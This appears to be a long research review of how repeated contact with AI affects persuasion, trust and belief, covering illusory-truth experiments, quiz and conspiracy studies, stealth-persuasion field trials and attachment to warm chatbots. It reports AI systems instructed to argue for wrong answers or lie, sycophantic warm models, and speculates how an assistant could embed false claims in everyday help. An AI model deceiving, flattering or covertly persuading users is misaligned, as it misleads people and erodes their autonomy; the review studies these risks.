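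Repetition also makes absurd claims seem slightly less false. Scientific American's *I Heard It Before, So It Must Be True* describes an experiment in which 503 people judged 80 statements ranging from obviously false to obviously true. Repetition clearly increased belief only in the moderately plausible ones. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, suspected that the measure was too crude to detect small changes in the others. They showed 232 Americans statements such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" five times each, then asked them to rate these and new statements on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). The average rating was −43.6 for new statements and −41.2 for repeated ones.

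Only 53% of the participants in that experiment rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones. Another 19% rated the two equally true, and 28% rated the repeated statements as less true. Each person judged just eight repeated and eight new statements, so some of the 28% must have done this by chance, but others may have become more certain that a claim was false each time they read it.

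An earlier study found that repetition increased the perceived truth of trivia about four times as much as that of conspiracy theories, but its trivia was more plausible to begin with. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) matched the two kinds of claim for plausibility. One repetition raised the average truth rating, on a six-point scale, by 0.08 points for conspiracy theories and 0.15 for trivia. Both effects were tiny, and the main test found no significant difference between them.

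#### Warnings and early judgements

Ye and colleagues found little evidence that warning people that some statements may be false reduces the effect. The average effect was 0.34 in studies that gave this warning before the first reading and 0.44 in studies that did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The studies also differed in other ways, and at least one experiment that tested a warning directly found that it reduced the effect.

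Asking people to judge whether each statement is true when they first read it seems to work much better. The effect of repetition averaged 0.10 in studies that did this, 0.42 in those that gave people an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were, and 0.47 in those where people simply read them. Judging a statement probably makes people think of relevant facts before it becomes familiar. But some experiments suggest that this protection disappears after about two days.

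Warning people about a specific claim can reverse the effect of repetition. In studies where people learned that a statement was false, or probably false, when they first read it, they later rated it as slightly less true than statements they had never seen. A general warning helps less, perhaps because it leaves people to work out which claims to doubt.

Orchinik and Rand's warning about chatbots had a clearer effect, perhaps because it concerned the AI's motives. Such a warning may help less against familiarity, since people may not notice that a claim seems true only because they have read it before.

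### What carries over to an AI

Applying these findings to chatbots takes some inference, because the experiments used advertisements, articles and lists of statements. The easiest comparison is with varied advertising, since an AI can readily rephrase a point or supply a new argument or example each time. Schumann and colleagues' results suggest that new wording would help persuade users who have little interest in a subject, and new arguments would help persuade those who care about it. If variation halved the loss from tedium in the numerical example, the overall shift would peak at 8 points instead of 7, and after six hearings it would be 6.5 points instead of 1.

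Varying the message might only delay the problem. Language models tend to reuse certain phrases and sentence patterns, which regular readers may learn to notice even when the content changes. This repetition could tire people as the recurring theme in the pen advertisements did, and it could also make it more obvious that an AI is repeating a point.

Rephrasing a claim is unlikely to prevent the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.63 when researchers repeated a statement's meaning in different words, compared with 0.36 when they repeated it exactly. The 0.63 figure rests on only 16 estimates and the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a claim must be repeated word for word to gain credibility. An AI could therefore make its claims more familiar without sounding repetitive.

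The setting may matter more than the wording. In a conversation plainly meant to persuade, a user who hears the same point for the fifth time has good reason to become suspicious, as Koch and Zerback's readers did. Ordinary use gives less reason for suspicion. An assistant might mention that a food supplement is safe while helping with a recipe, a shopping list and a training plan over several weeks. Each mention looks like part of an answer, and the gaps between them make the repetition less tedious. The user may also be thinking about dinner or exercise rather than whether the claim is true, much like participants who rated how interesting statements were. If the claim is false, the illusory truth effect should be relatively strong under these conditions.

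Even then, repeating one claim would have a limited effect, because most of the change comes from the first few repetitions and is small for claims that people have reason to doubt. The concern is greater for people who repeatedly see many false claims, as content moderators do, or who rely on one AI for information about many subjects, because many of their beliefs could each shift slightly.

Chatbot users also have more control than people in a laboratory. They can change the subject, tell the AI to stop bringing something up or close the app. Wear-out might therefore lead to shorter or less frequent conversations before it affects anyone's opinions.

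## Do people become easier to persuade over repeated encounters with an AI?

Experiments so far do not show that repeated encounters with an AI make people easier to persuade. In the experiment that came closest to measuring this, people followed an AI's arguments less and less during a quiz, apparently because they caught it arguing for wrong answers. Experiments lasting several weeks have found small changes in opinion or none, but they measured the total change in opinion, not whether people became easier to persuade.

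### A quiz in which people grew more resistant

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with human persuaders. They paid 888 people for correct answers on a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. A fifth worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude or another participant. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

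For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its messages might not be helpful. They chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with humans. When that answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with humans.

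In a second experiment, the persuader was DeepSeek v3, another model from 2024. Liu and colleagues then looked at how persuasion changed over the ten questions in both experiments:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over humans at the first question | about 13 points | about 7 points | – |
| Change per question, all arguments | −1.0 | −0.8 | no significant change |
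| Change per question, arguing for the right answer | −0.45 | −0.43 | +0.24 |
| Change per question, arguing for the wrong answer | −1.58 | −1.29 | −0.03 |

On these trends, Claude's lead over humans would shrink to about 4 points by the tenth question, and DeepSeek's would disappear. The declines for wrong answers were statistically significant, while those for right answers could be due to chance.

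This comes close to measuring susceptibility, because every question was new. Boredom with the quiz probably does not explain the decline, since people who talked with human persuaders followed them as often at the end as at the beginning. But the human persuaders were also getting practice, and may have improved just enough to offset growing resistance among the quiz takers. In that case, the resistance would not be specific to AI.

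People seem to have become more resistant after seeing through a false argument. Liu and colleagues looked for cases where someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer even though the AI had argued for the wrong one. After such a case, the share of answers that followed the AI fell from 72.6% to 60.5% for Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% for DeepSeek. The comparison itself may account for some of this drop, because the questions before a person's first such case cannot include one on which they confidently resisted a false argument. But it is unlikely to account for all of it, because the same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no change, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

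Another possibility is that people tired of the models' style. The researchers had a newer Claude model count repetitive phrasing and rhetorical devices, and it found an average of 5.3 per conversation for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for humans. But Claude reused its earlier words hardly more than humans did, and humans' reuse of words increased faster during the quiz. A tiresome style should also have made true arguments less persuasive by about as much as false ones, but the decline was mainly in false arguments. That fits distrust better, though the small decline for true arguments means weariness may also have contributed.

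These results come from exploratory analyses, which are more likely than planned ones to turn up chance patterns. The models are also old. More importantly, the AI argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people had many opportunities to catch it. Everyday assistants are right far more often, and their users may have little reason to become suspicious. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the correct answers later followed a reliable adviser much more often than an unreliable one. Repeated contact could therefore make people easier or harder to persuade, depending on how often the AI is right and whether they can tell.

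### When people cannot tell that an AI is wrong

Some quiz takers already knew the correct answers, but people often ask an AI about subjects on which they cannot easily judge the reply. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They instructed the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth.

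People whom the AI had argued into believing a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than people in the debunking group did, and they reported more trust in AI. They might have been easier to persuade if they had gone back to it the next day, which would be the opposite of what happened in the quiz. Costello and colleagues did not test a second persuasion attempt, so this is a guess. They found that a later correction could reverse the effect on belief, and that telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

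Users can also hear from someone else that an AI is unreliable. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. Some first read a short message that the AI was biased against their political party. The message reduced persuasion by 28%, and people who read it pushed back more during the conversation.

In this case, the AI was correcting misconceptions, so the added resistance left people more mistaken than they would otherwise have been. The quiz takers had become more resistant mainly to false arguments, probably because they could judge some answers for themselves. People who distrust an AI because of its reputation aren't relying on their own judgment of its answers, and may reject good arguments along with bad ones. Over several years, regular users will probably hear a lot about AI companies and their politics,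 which could change how persuadable they are as much as their conversations with the AI do.

### Four weekly conversations on one topic

In the Talk2AI project, Italian adults talked with an AI model in four weekly sessions, keeping the same topic and model throughout. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation, and the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each session, participants rated how strong their initial arguments still seemed and how much the conversation had changed their views. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of the 770 people in the final dataset.

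Convictions stayed largely stable over the four weeks, but this doesn't establish that people resist an AI's arguments even after hearing them repeatedly. Participants gave their first rating after the first conversation, so there is no rating from before the conversations began. The ratings would have been just as stable if the first conversation had weakened most people's convictions and the next three had added nothing.

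The AI may not have argued very hard to change anyone's mind either. Carrillo and colleagues list the instructions that the platform added to participants' messages. These instructions told the model to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject, but they didn't give it a position to argue for. In the large British experiments, by contrast, the researchers assigned the AI a position and told it to persuade.

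The platform also encouraged participants to challenge the AI by offering them ready-made openings, such as "What you wrote is incorrect because…", in the first three rounds of each conversation. Tomaino found that people tend to argue back less with an AI, and these openings may have counteracted that tendency. Ordinary users might therefore be less resistant than the Talk2AI participants.

People who trusted language models more reported larger changes in their views, as did people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of effortful thinking. The last result seems to conflict with the finding by Jones and colleagues that people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Such people may engage more with good arguments and also be better at spotting bad ones. The results might also differ because Talk2AI relied on people's own reports of how much they had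 changed, and reflective people may notice or admit a change more readily.

Self-reports also make the other correlations hard to interpret. An agreeable person may say out of politeness that a conversation influenced them. Trust and persuasion could also affect each other. Participants rated their trust before every session, so later ratings may reflect earlier conversations. At most, these correlations show that some people report more change than others, though the paper's title implies that AI can persuade only certain kinds of people.

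Talk2AI apparently had no control group without an AI. Having such a group write about the same topic every week would have shown how much convictions change when people simply think about a subject repeatedly. The dropout rate was also high, so the people who stayed may have been unusually interested in the topic.

### Three weeks with a recipe assistant

Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion at First Sight?*, tested whether people come to trust an assistant through regular use and then become more open to its recommendations. For 15 weekdays, 242 people in the Netherlands received daily invitations to get a recipe from a chatbot, which followed a fixed script. On days 5, 10 and 15, it also recommended a lemonade to go with the meal. The flavour changed each time, but the brand was always Belvoir, which the researchers chose because it was not well known. Participants then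 answered questions on seven-point scales:

| | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the brand | 4.55 | 4.76 | 4.91 |
| Intention to buy it | 4.04 | 4.07 | 4.30 |
| Trust in the assistant | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| Correlation between trust and attitude to the brand | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

People liked the brand more over time, and Ischen and colleagues conclude that persuasion takes some interaction to develop. But a growing cumulative effect does not mean that participants became easier to persuade. Liking rose by 0.21 points between days 5 and 10 and by 0.15 between days 10 and 15, a difference too small to mean much.

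Growing trust cannot explain the rise in the average, because average trust hardly changed. Trust may still have mattered for individuals, since people who trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10 tended to like the brand more than usual on day 15. But there was no such link between trust on day 5 and liking on day 10, or between trust and the intention to buy at any point. One significant result among several tests is weak evidence that trust makes people more persuadable.

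The number of conversations had no detectable effect on trust, but the experiment was very unlikely to detect one because almost everyone had the same amount of exposure. Participants earned a bonus for completing at least 80% of their daily conversations, and on average they completed 4.7 of every 5.

The experiment also lacked a group that used the assistant without seeing the recommendations, so participants might have warmed to Belvoir only because the questionnaires kept mentioning it. The researchers asked about two other drinks brands that the assistant never recommended, but analysed only the scores for Belvoir. If attitudes to the other brands had risen as much, the recommendations would probably not have been the cause.

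Even if the recommendations did cause the rise, the experiment covered only the first three mentions of an unfamiliar brand, in three flavours and a week apart. Advertising research would predict a rise at this stage, well before wear-out. A modern assistant that recommended the same brand every day for a year could have a very different effect.

### How the effects of several sessions add up

A simple formula shows how large a total shift repeated sessions could produce. Suppose that each session moves a person's opinion by d points, and that a share r of the accumulated shift remains when the next session begins. After the first session, the total is d. By the second session, it has faded to dr, and the new conversation adds another d. Continuing in this way gives:

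total after n sessions = d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If d is 5 points and r is 0.4, the total shift is 5 points after one session, 7 after two, 7.8 after three and 8.1 after four, and it levels off at about 8.3. Almost all of the shift happens in the first few sessions, even though each session is as persuasive as the last.

The value of 0.4 comes from the one-month follow-up in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, so it applies only to monthly sessions. More frequent sessions leave less time for the effect to fade. If 40% of the effect remained after a month and it faded at a steady rate, about 80% would remain after a week and 97% after a day. Weekly sessions could then move an opinion by up to 25 points and daily sessions by up to 167 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

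At least one of the formula's assumptions must therefore be wrong for frequent sessions. The most doubtful is that every session moves the person equally far. Later sessions may move people less because the AI has run out of new arguments or because their ratings are already near the end of the scale. People may also hear opposing arguments from friends or in the news between sessions, and become better at answering the AI.

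The effect of a conversation probably does not fade at a steady rate either. If it shrank to 40% of its previous size each month, about 1% would be left after five months. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh of the AI's effect remained five to ten months after a single conversation. People may lose much of a shift quickly and keep the rest for a long time, in which case the formula would underestimate the lasting effect of many conversations. Repetition could also make each shift last longer, as spaced practice helps people remember facts.

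The formula can be extended to cover changes in susceptibility. The next table uses weekly sessions, a starting shift of 5 points, and 80% of the accumulated shift remaining after each week. It compares a person whose susceptibility stays constant with people whose susceptibility falls or rises by 10% at every session.

| Number of sessions | Susceptibility falls | Susceptibility stays constant | Susceptibility rises |
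|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 14.8 | 17.6 |
| 8 | 13.1 | 20.8 | 32.9 |

The totals are almost the same after two sessions but very different after eight, so short trials could miss a steady change in susceptibility that would matter a lot over several months.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

An AI can try to persuade people openly or covertly. Overt persuasion happens in a conversation plainly devoted to it, while stealth persuasion means slipping arguments into ordinary use. Most experiments on AI persuasion have used conversations devoted to a single issue. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a field experiment that compared the two. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

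- One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, this was equivalent to changing the answers of 1% of people with stealth persuasion and 21% with the overt conversation.

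With three groups of equal size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations, and adjusting for people's initial views would reduce it. The true effect of stealth persuasion could therefore be zero or a few times larger than the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to the effect of the overt conversation.

This is good evidence that stealth persuasion on one political issue had little cumulative effect. It does not show whether eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use changed people's susceptibility, because everyone who had the overt conversation had first used a chatbot for eight weeks. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations would mean that regular use had made people more resistant if new users would have moved by 0.50, but easier to persuade if new users would have moved by only 0.25. To find out, the experiment would have needed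 another group that had the overt conversation at the start.

After eight weeks of regular use, a single conversation with an AI could still change the answers of about one person in five, so regular use had not made people immune to persuasion by an AI.

The experiment also doesn't show whether stealth persuasion itself made people easier or harder to persuade. After eight weeks with the persuasive chatbot, people might have become suspicious of it, or they might have accepted its view of the economy as normal. Giving them the same overt conversation at the end, preferably on a new issue, would have shown whether they reacted differently from people who had used the ordinary chatbot.

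The small average effect could mean that stealth persuasion is powerful but the topic rarely came up, or that the topic came up often but each discussion barely moved people. Suppose it came up for only one in ten people, and the average of 0.034 standard deviations includes everyone else in the group. The effect on those who did discuss the policy would then be about 0.34 standard deviations, nearly as large as that of the overt conversation. Now suppose the topic came up once a week for everybody, and 80% of the accumulated shift remained from one week to the next. According to the formula, each discussion would then have moved people by only about 0.008 standard deviations.

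Timing may also explain part of the gap. The overt conversation came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had little time to fade if the researchers measured attitudes soon afterwards. By then, much of the effect of stealth arguments from the first weeks would have faded.

People who noticed that the chatbot kept returning to the same argument may also have discounted that argument, in which case a subtler chatbot might have persuaded them more. If people who disliked the chatbot's arguments stopped using it, the results from those who remained would overstate how persuasive it was.

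### Why persuasion looks weaker outside the laboratory

The field experiment contrasts sharply with survey experiments in which researchers ask people to talk to an AI about politics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two such experiments with 19,145 participants, and found that the models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Kalla, who worked on both studies, concludes from the field experiment that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

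Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. AI would save a campaign some money, but far less than one might expect given that it can produce arguments almost for free.

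People seem reluctant to discuss politics with an AI. Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters, of whom only 1.7% replied. If a conversation moved each voter who replied by 9.4 points, the average in the large British experiments, the average shift among all the voters contacted would be 0.16 points.

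However, 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged with the chatbot for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 voters, that would be about 17 to 34 people. They had far more exposure than participants in a typical experiment, and an average across all 10,000 would hide almost any effect on them. They also chose to continue, so they may have been unusually interested in politics or already agreed with the campaign.

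Tadepalli also points out that Democrats did better than the polls had predicted, even though Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising. This is weak evidence about conversations with chatbots, because most of the spending went on advertisements. Many other things also influence an election, and Republicans might have done slightly worse without the advertisements. OpenAI's first report on covert foreign campaigns covered five that had used ChatGPT, none of which had gained much of an audience. This suggests that the campaigns struggled to get attention, but it doesn't show how persuasive their messages would have been if people had read them.

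If attention is the main obstacle, AI should persuade people in daily life about as well as in experiments whenever they are willing to discuss the subject. Disclosing the AI's purpose might still matter, because people who know it is meant to persuade them can be more careful. The evidence is mixed. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories, which still fell by 9.1 points. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive on political issues. Orchinik and Rand's warning also worked in political conversations.

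The subject may explain the difference. People may accept strong evidence against a factual claim even when they know which view the AI is arguing for, but become more cautious when the question is partly about values. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by only 3.8 points. Whatever the subject, a chatbot can't persuade people who would never start a political conversation with it.

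The gap between laboratory and field results may also exist because the field trials have been too short or too narrow. Kalla's experiment lasted eight weeks and covered one economic policy, a subject that few people discuss with a chatbot every day. People much more readily ask an assistant about their health, purchases and work, and on these subjects the AI already has the user's attention because the user has asked for its opinion. The lemonade experiment is closer to this situation. Liking for the recommended brand rose, but the experiment cannot show that the recommendations caused the increase.

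Concealing an AI's purpose does not by itself make its persuasion weak. Participants in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did not know the AI's aim either, yet it got many more of them to sign. Those conversations were about the petition's subject throughout, whereas the stealth chatbot in Kalla's experiment had to wait for its topic to come up and then fit its arguments into a conversation about something else. It may have been less persuasive just because it gave people fewer arguments.

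Researchers could test this by counting how many arguments each person received. If an argument in ordinary use moved people about as much as one in a dedicated conversation, the effect would be small because people received few arguments, and an AI that people consulted constantly on one subject could have a large effect. If each argument moved people less, they would be ignoring or resisting the arguments the AI inserted, and longer exposure would matter less. A year-long trial covering several everyday subjects would help decide between these explanations.

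## Does regular use make people trust an AI more or take on its judgements?

Regular use does not seem to make people trust AI steadily more. Over weeks or months, people can grow attached to an AI or feel more dependent on it while their opinion of it stays the same or gets worse. But they gradually take on an AI's judgements, including its mistakes, even when it isn't trying to persuade them.

An AI could influence people without giving them an argument to resist. Someone who is fond of an AI may give its opinions the benefit of the doubt, and someone who has seen it make hundreds of judgements may begin to judge things the same way without noticing.

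### A month with a warm or a cool AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports a study of how a bond with an AI develops. In a four-week trial, 2,028 people talked to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

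The researchers varied the model's warmth by altering its internal workings. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Using thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cool, the researchers found a pattern of numbers that made warm replies more likely when added to the model's own numbers. Adding the pattern made the model joke, express feelings and talk about itself, while subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. They created five versions of the model by adding or subtracting different amounts of the pattern. In tests, users could hardly change the style of a model altered this way, whereas they can often persuade a model to ignore an instruction to be warm.

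The table compares the warm versions with the cool ones. Participants gave all the ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Warm versions compared with cool ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher | advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | no significant difference | no significant change in the difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | rose by 1.9 points a week on average |
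| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points higher | fell by 1.7 points a week on average |
| Wanting the AI's help or acting on its advice | 2.7 points higher | – |

The warm versions' advantage shrank over time, about half because people found them less engaging and half because people found the cool versions more engaging. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two, so people apparently did not mistake friendliness for competence.

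Most of the increase in sadness, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI altogether. In earlier weeks, they were only facing a weekend without it. The question may therefore have meant something different at the end, so the increase may not be a sign of a deepening bond. Averaging it to 1.9 points a week also makes it look more gradual than it was.

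At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, which is some further evidence of attachment. Their odds of doing so were twice as high as those of people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, whereas 45% came to both want it and like it more. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version of the AI, and very warm versions put some people off.

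Warmth had only a small effect on "reliance", Kirk and colleagues' measure of whether people sought the AI's help or acted on its advice. The topic of conversation mattered more. The half of participants who talked about their feelings and personal lives scored 8.6 points higher than those who talked about UK policies, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The measure does not show whether people checked the advice before acting on it, so a high score could reflect sensible use.

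#### Beliefs about AI and about policies

After a month, people who had talked to a warm version of the model rated AI 11 points higher than the others on how conscious it seems. They also rated it 5 points higher on whether it really is conscious and has feelings, although most people still thought it is not. Nobody had asked the model to argue that it was conscious, so people seem to have drawn this conclusion from the way it talked.

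A single session with a warm version changed belief in AI consciousness by only 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues infer that people need repeated contact before they change their beliefs about AI in general. However, people who had a single session answered these questions roughly a month later, while the others answered on their last day with the AI. The single session may have had an effect that faded during that month.

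In the trial's policy conversations, the AI argued for a proposal that the participant had picked from a list of 25, and participants rated their support before and after each conversation. Comparing the first week's shifts in support with the fourth's would give some idea of whether people became easier to persuade. The paper's main results cover attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, but not these shifts. Even with them, it would be hard to rule out that any difference arose because people chose the topics they cared about most first.

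We therefore can't tell from this trial whether attachment makes people more persuadable. The warm versions were also more sycophantic, meaning they tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of warmth than the trial used. Someone attached to such an AI might mostly hear their own opinions back, which could make them more certain of those opinions but not necessarily easier to persuade.

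### Trust over days and months

People's opinions of an AI may improve quickly at first. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. How competent and useful they found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated contact than on whether it knew anything about them. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) reports that a group who actively used an AI became more comfortable seeking personal help from it and discussing their health with it.

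Everyone in *Tailored to you* used an AI, so some of the change might have come from thinking about relationships every day or answering the same questions repeatedly. The researchers also removed anyone who missed a session, so the people who remained probably liked the AI more than average. But an early improvement is plausible, because new users have a lot to learn about what an AI can do. It is also consistent with the month-long trial, where ratings of helpfulness were fairly stable.

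Over a longer period, people may become less willing to delegate tasks to AI. WRKdefined, a podcast network, describes a study that surveyed more than 1,000 Americans six times over ten months. They became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to tell it about themselves, especially for personally meaningful activities. Their willingness to delegate professional writing was fairly stable. People who trusted AI more, or saw it as more human-like, were more willing to do both. The podcast's summary does not give the size of the declines.

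The survey appears to be one that the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute, ran in the United States. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* describes a six-wave project on the same topics, including delegation and disclosure. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports that the project ran from September 2024 to July 2025 and began with 1,007 people, about three-quarters of whom used AI.

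About half of the participants had dropped out by the end. Henestrosa reports 514 people in the last wave, while Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, reports 434. The proportion of AI users was the same at the beginning and the end, so users and non-users seem to have dropped out at similar rates. Enthusiastic users might still have been more or less likely to stay than reluctant ones.

A more serious problem is that public opinion of AI was worsening in the United States at the time. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Most people in the panel were older, but negative views became more common in every age group. News and conversations with friends could have made people less willing to delegate to AI even if their own experience with it had been good.

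The decline also does not mean that people were using AI less or checking it more. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, people's average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 over more than a year, even though they reported less motivation to use it. The parts of the score that measure excessive use and over-reliance both rose. Someone may dislike handing work to an AI but do so more often because colleagues expect faster results. Their answers to a survey about willingness would then look like growing caution even as they relied on AI more.

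#### How human-like an AI seems

The link between trust and delegation found in surveys could run in either direction, since people who delegate successfully may come to trust AI. The experiment in *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements* gives better evidence about the cause. In it, 397 people did writing tasks with AI systems designed to be more or less human-like. Participants found the more human-like versions more trustworthy and used more of their text.

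Participants tended to underestimate how much the AI had contributed, especially when it seemed human-like. A person who mistakes an AI's sentences for their own has little reason to question the opinions in them. Because the tasks were short, the experiment doesn't show that trust grows with use, only that an AI's design can affect trust from the start.

### Trust after an AI has misled someone

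Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories give only weak evidence that an AI gains more trust by misleading people than by correcting them. In the first experiment, participants' trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the AI argued for a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 points when it argued against one.

The difference between the groups was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. It was the same size in the second experiment but could have been due to chance. In an analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, the difference was the same size but reversed, and people who heard the case against the theory trusted AI more. So it's unclear which group trusted AI more.

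The increase in both groups is more informative, because even people who heard misleading arguments trusted AI more afterwards than before. However, any pleasant and informative conversation might have raised trust somewhat, and the study had no neutral conversation for comparison.

In both experiments, correcting the AI's false claims left people's belief lower than it had been at the start. People whom the AI had misled learned about the deception and then had another conversation in which an AI rebutted the claims. In the first experiment, their belief had risen by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, then fell by 19.2 points after the correction, ending nearly 6 points below where it started.

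These corrections came in the same sitting and addressed claims the researchers had on record. Beliefs picked up over months of ordinary use would be harder to correct, since nobody would know exactly which claims had caused them. The misleading conversations also slightly raised belief in conspiracy theories that the AI had not discussed, so correcting only the original claims might leave some of this broader change in place.

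Costello and colleagues also looked at who was easiest to persuade, by measuring the gap in final beliefs between people who had heard the case for a theory and people who had heard the case against it. The gap was 5.4 points wider for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, which fits the correlation between trust and opinion change in Talk2AI. But it was 4.2 points narrower among frequent users of AI.

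People who trusted AI more therefore tended to be easier to persuade, while frequent users tended to be harder to persuade. Experience may teach people about an AI's weaknesses, or people who are hard to persuade may feel more comfortable using AI often. The correlation is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that regular use makes people much easier to persuade.

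### How people pick up an AI's bias

People can also learn from an AI by watching what it does. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which an AI answered simple questions without giving reasons. Many participants began to make the same errors as the AI.

In the first experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, seeing each group for half a second, and decided whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition AI on these answers, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new groups, a much larger bias than people had shown.

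The AI had exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If an AI can't find a reliable pattern in its training data, it can improve its score by choosing the more common answer more often. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it answered "sad" every time. An AI trained on the correct answers showed almost no bias and was right 96% of the time.

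Another 50 people did the task alone for 150 rounds, answering "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 more rounds with the AI. In each round they answered first, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Other groups did the same but saw answers from people, or were misled about whether the answers came from an AI or a person.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "Sad" answers in the first block | "Sad" answers in the last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
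|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| Human | Human | no significant change | no significant change | 11.3% |

People gave the "sad" answers in the table before they saw their partner's answer in that round, so they could not have been copying it or going along with it. They had learned from previous rounds to answer "sad" more often, and by the end they were nearly as biased as the AI.

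People did not become more biased when they knew that their partners were human. This was partly because the human answers were less biased, at about 55% "sad", and partly because people gave more weight to answers they thought came from an AI. They were almost three times as likely to change their minds when human answers were labelled "AI" as when those answers were labelled "human".

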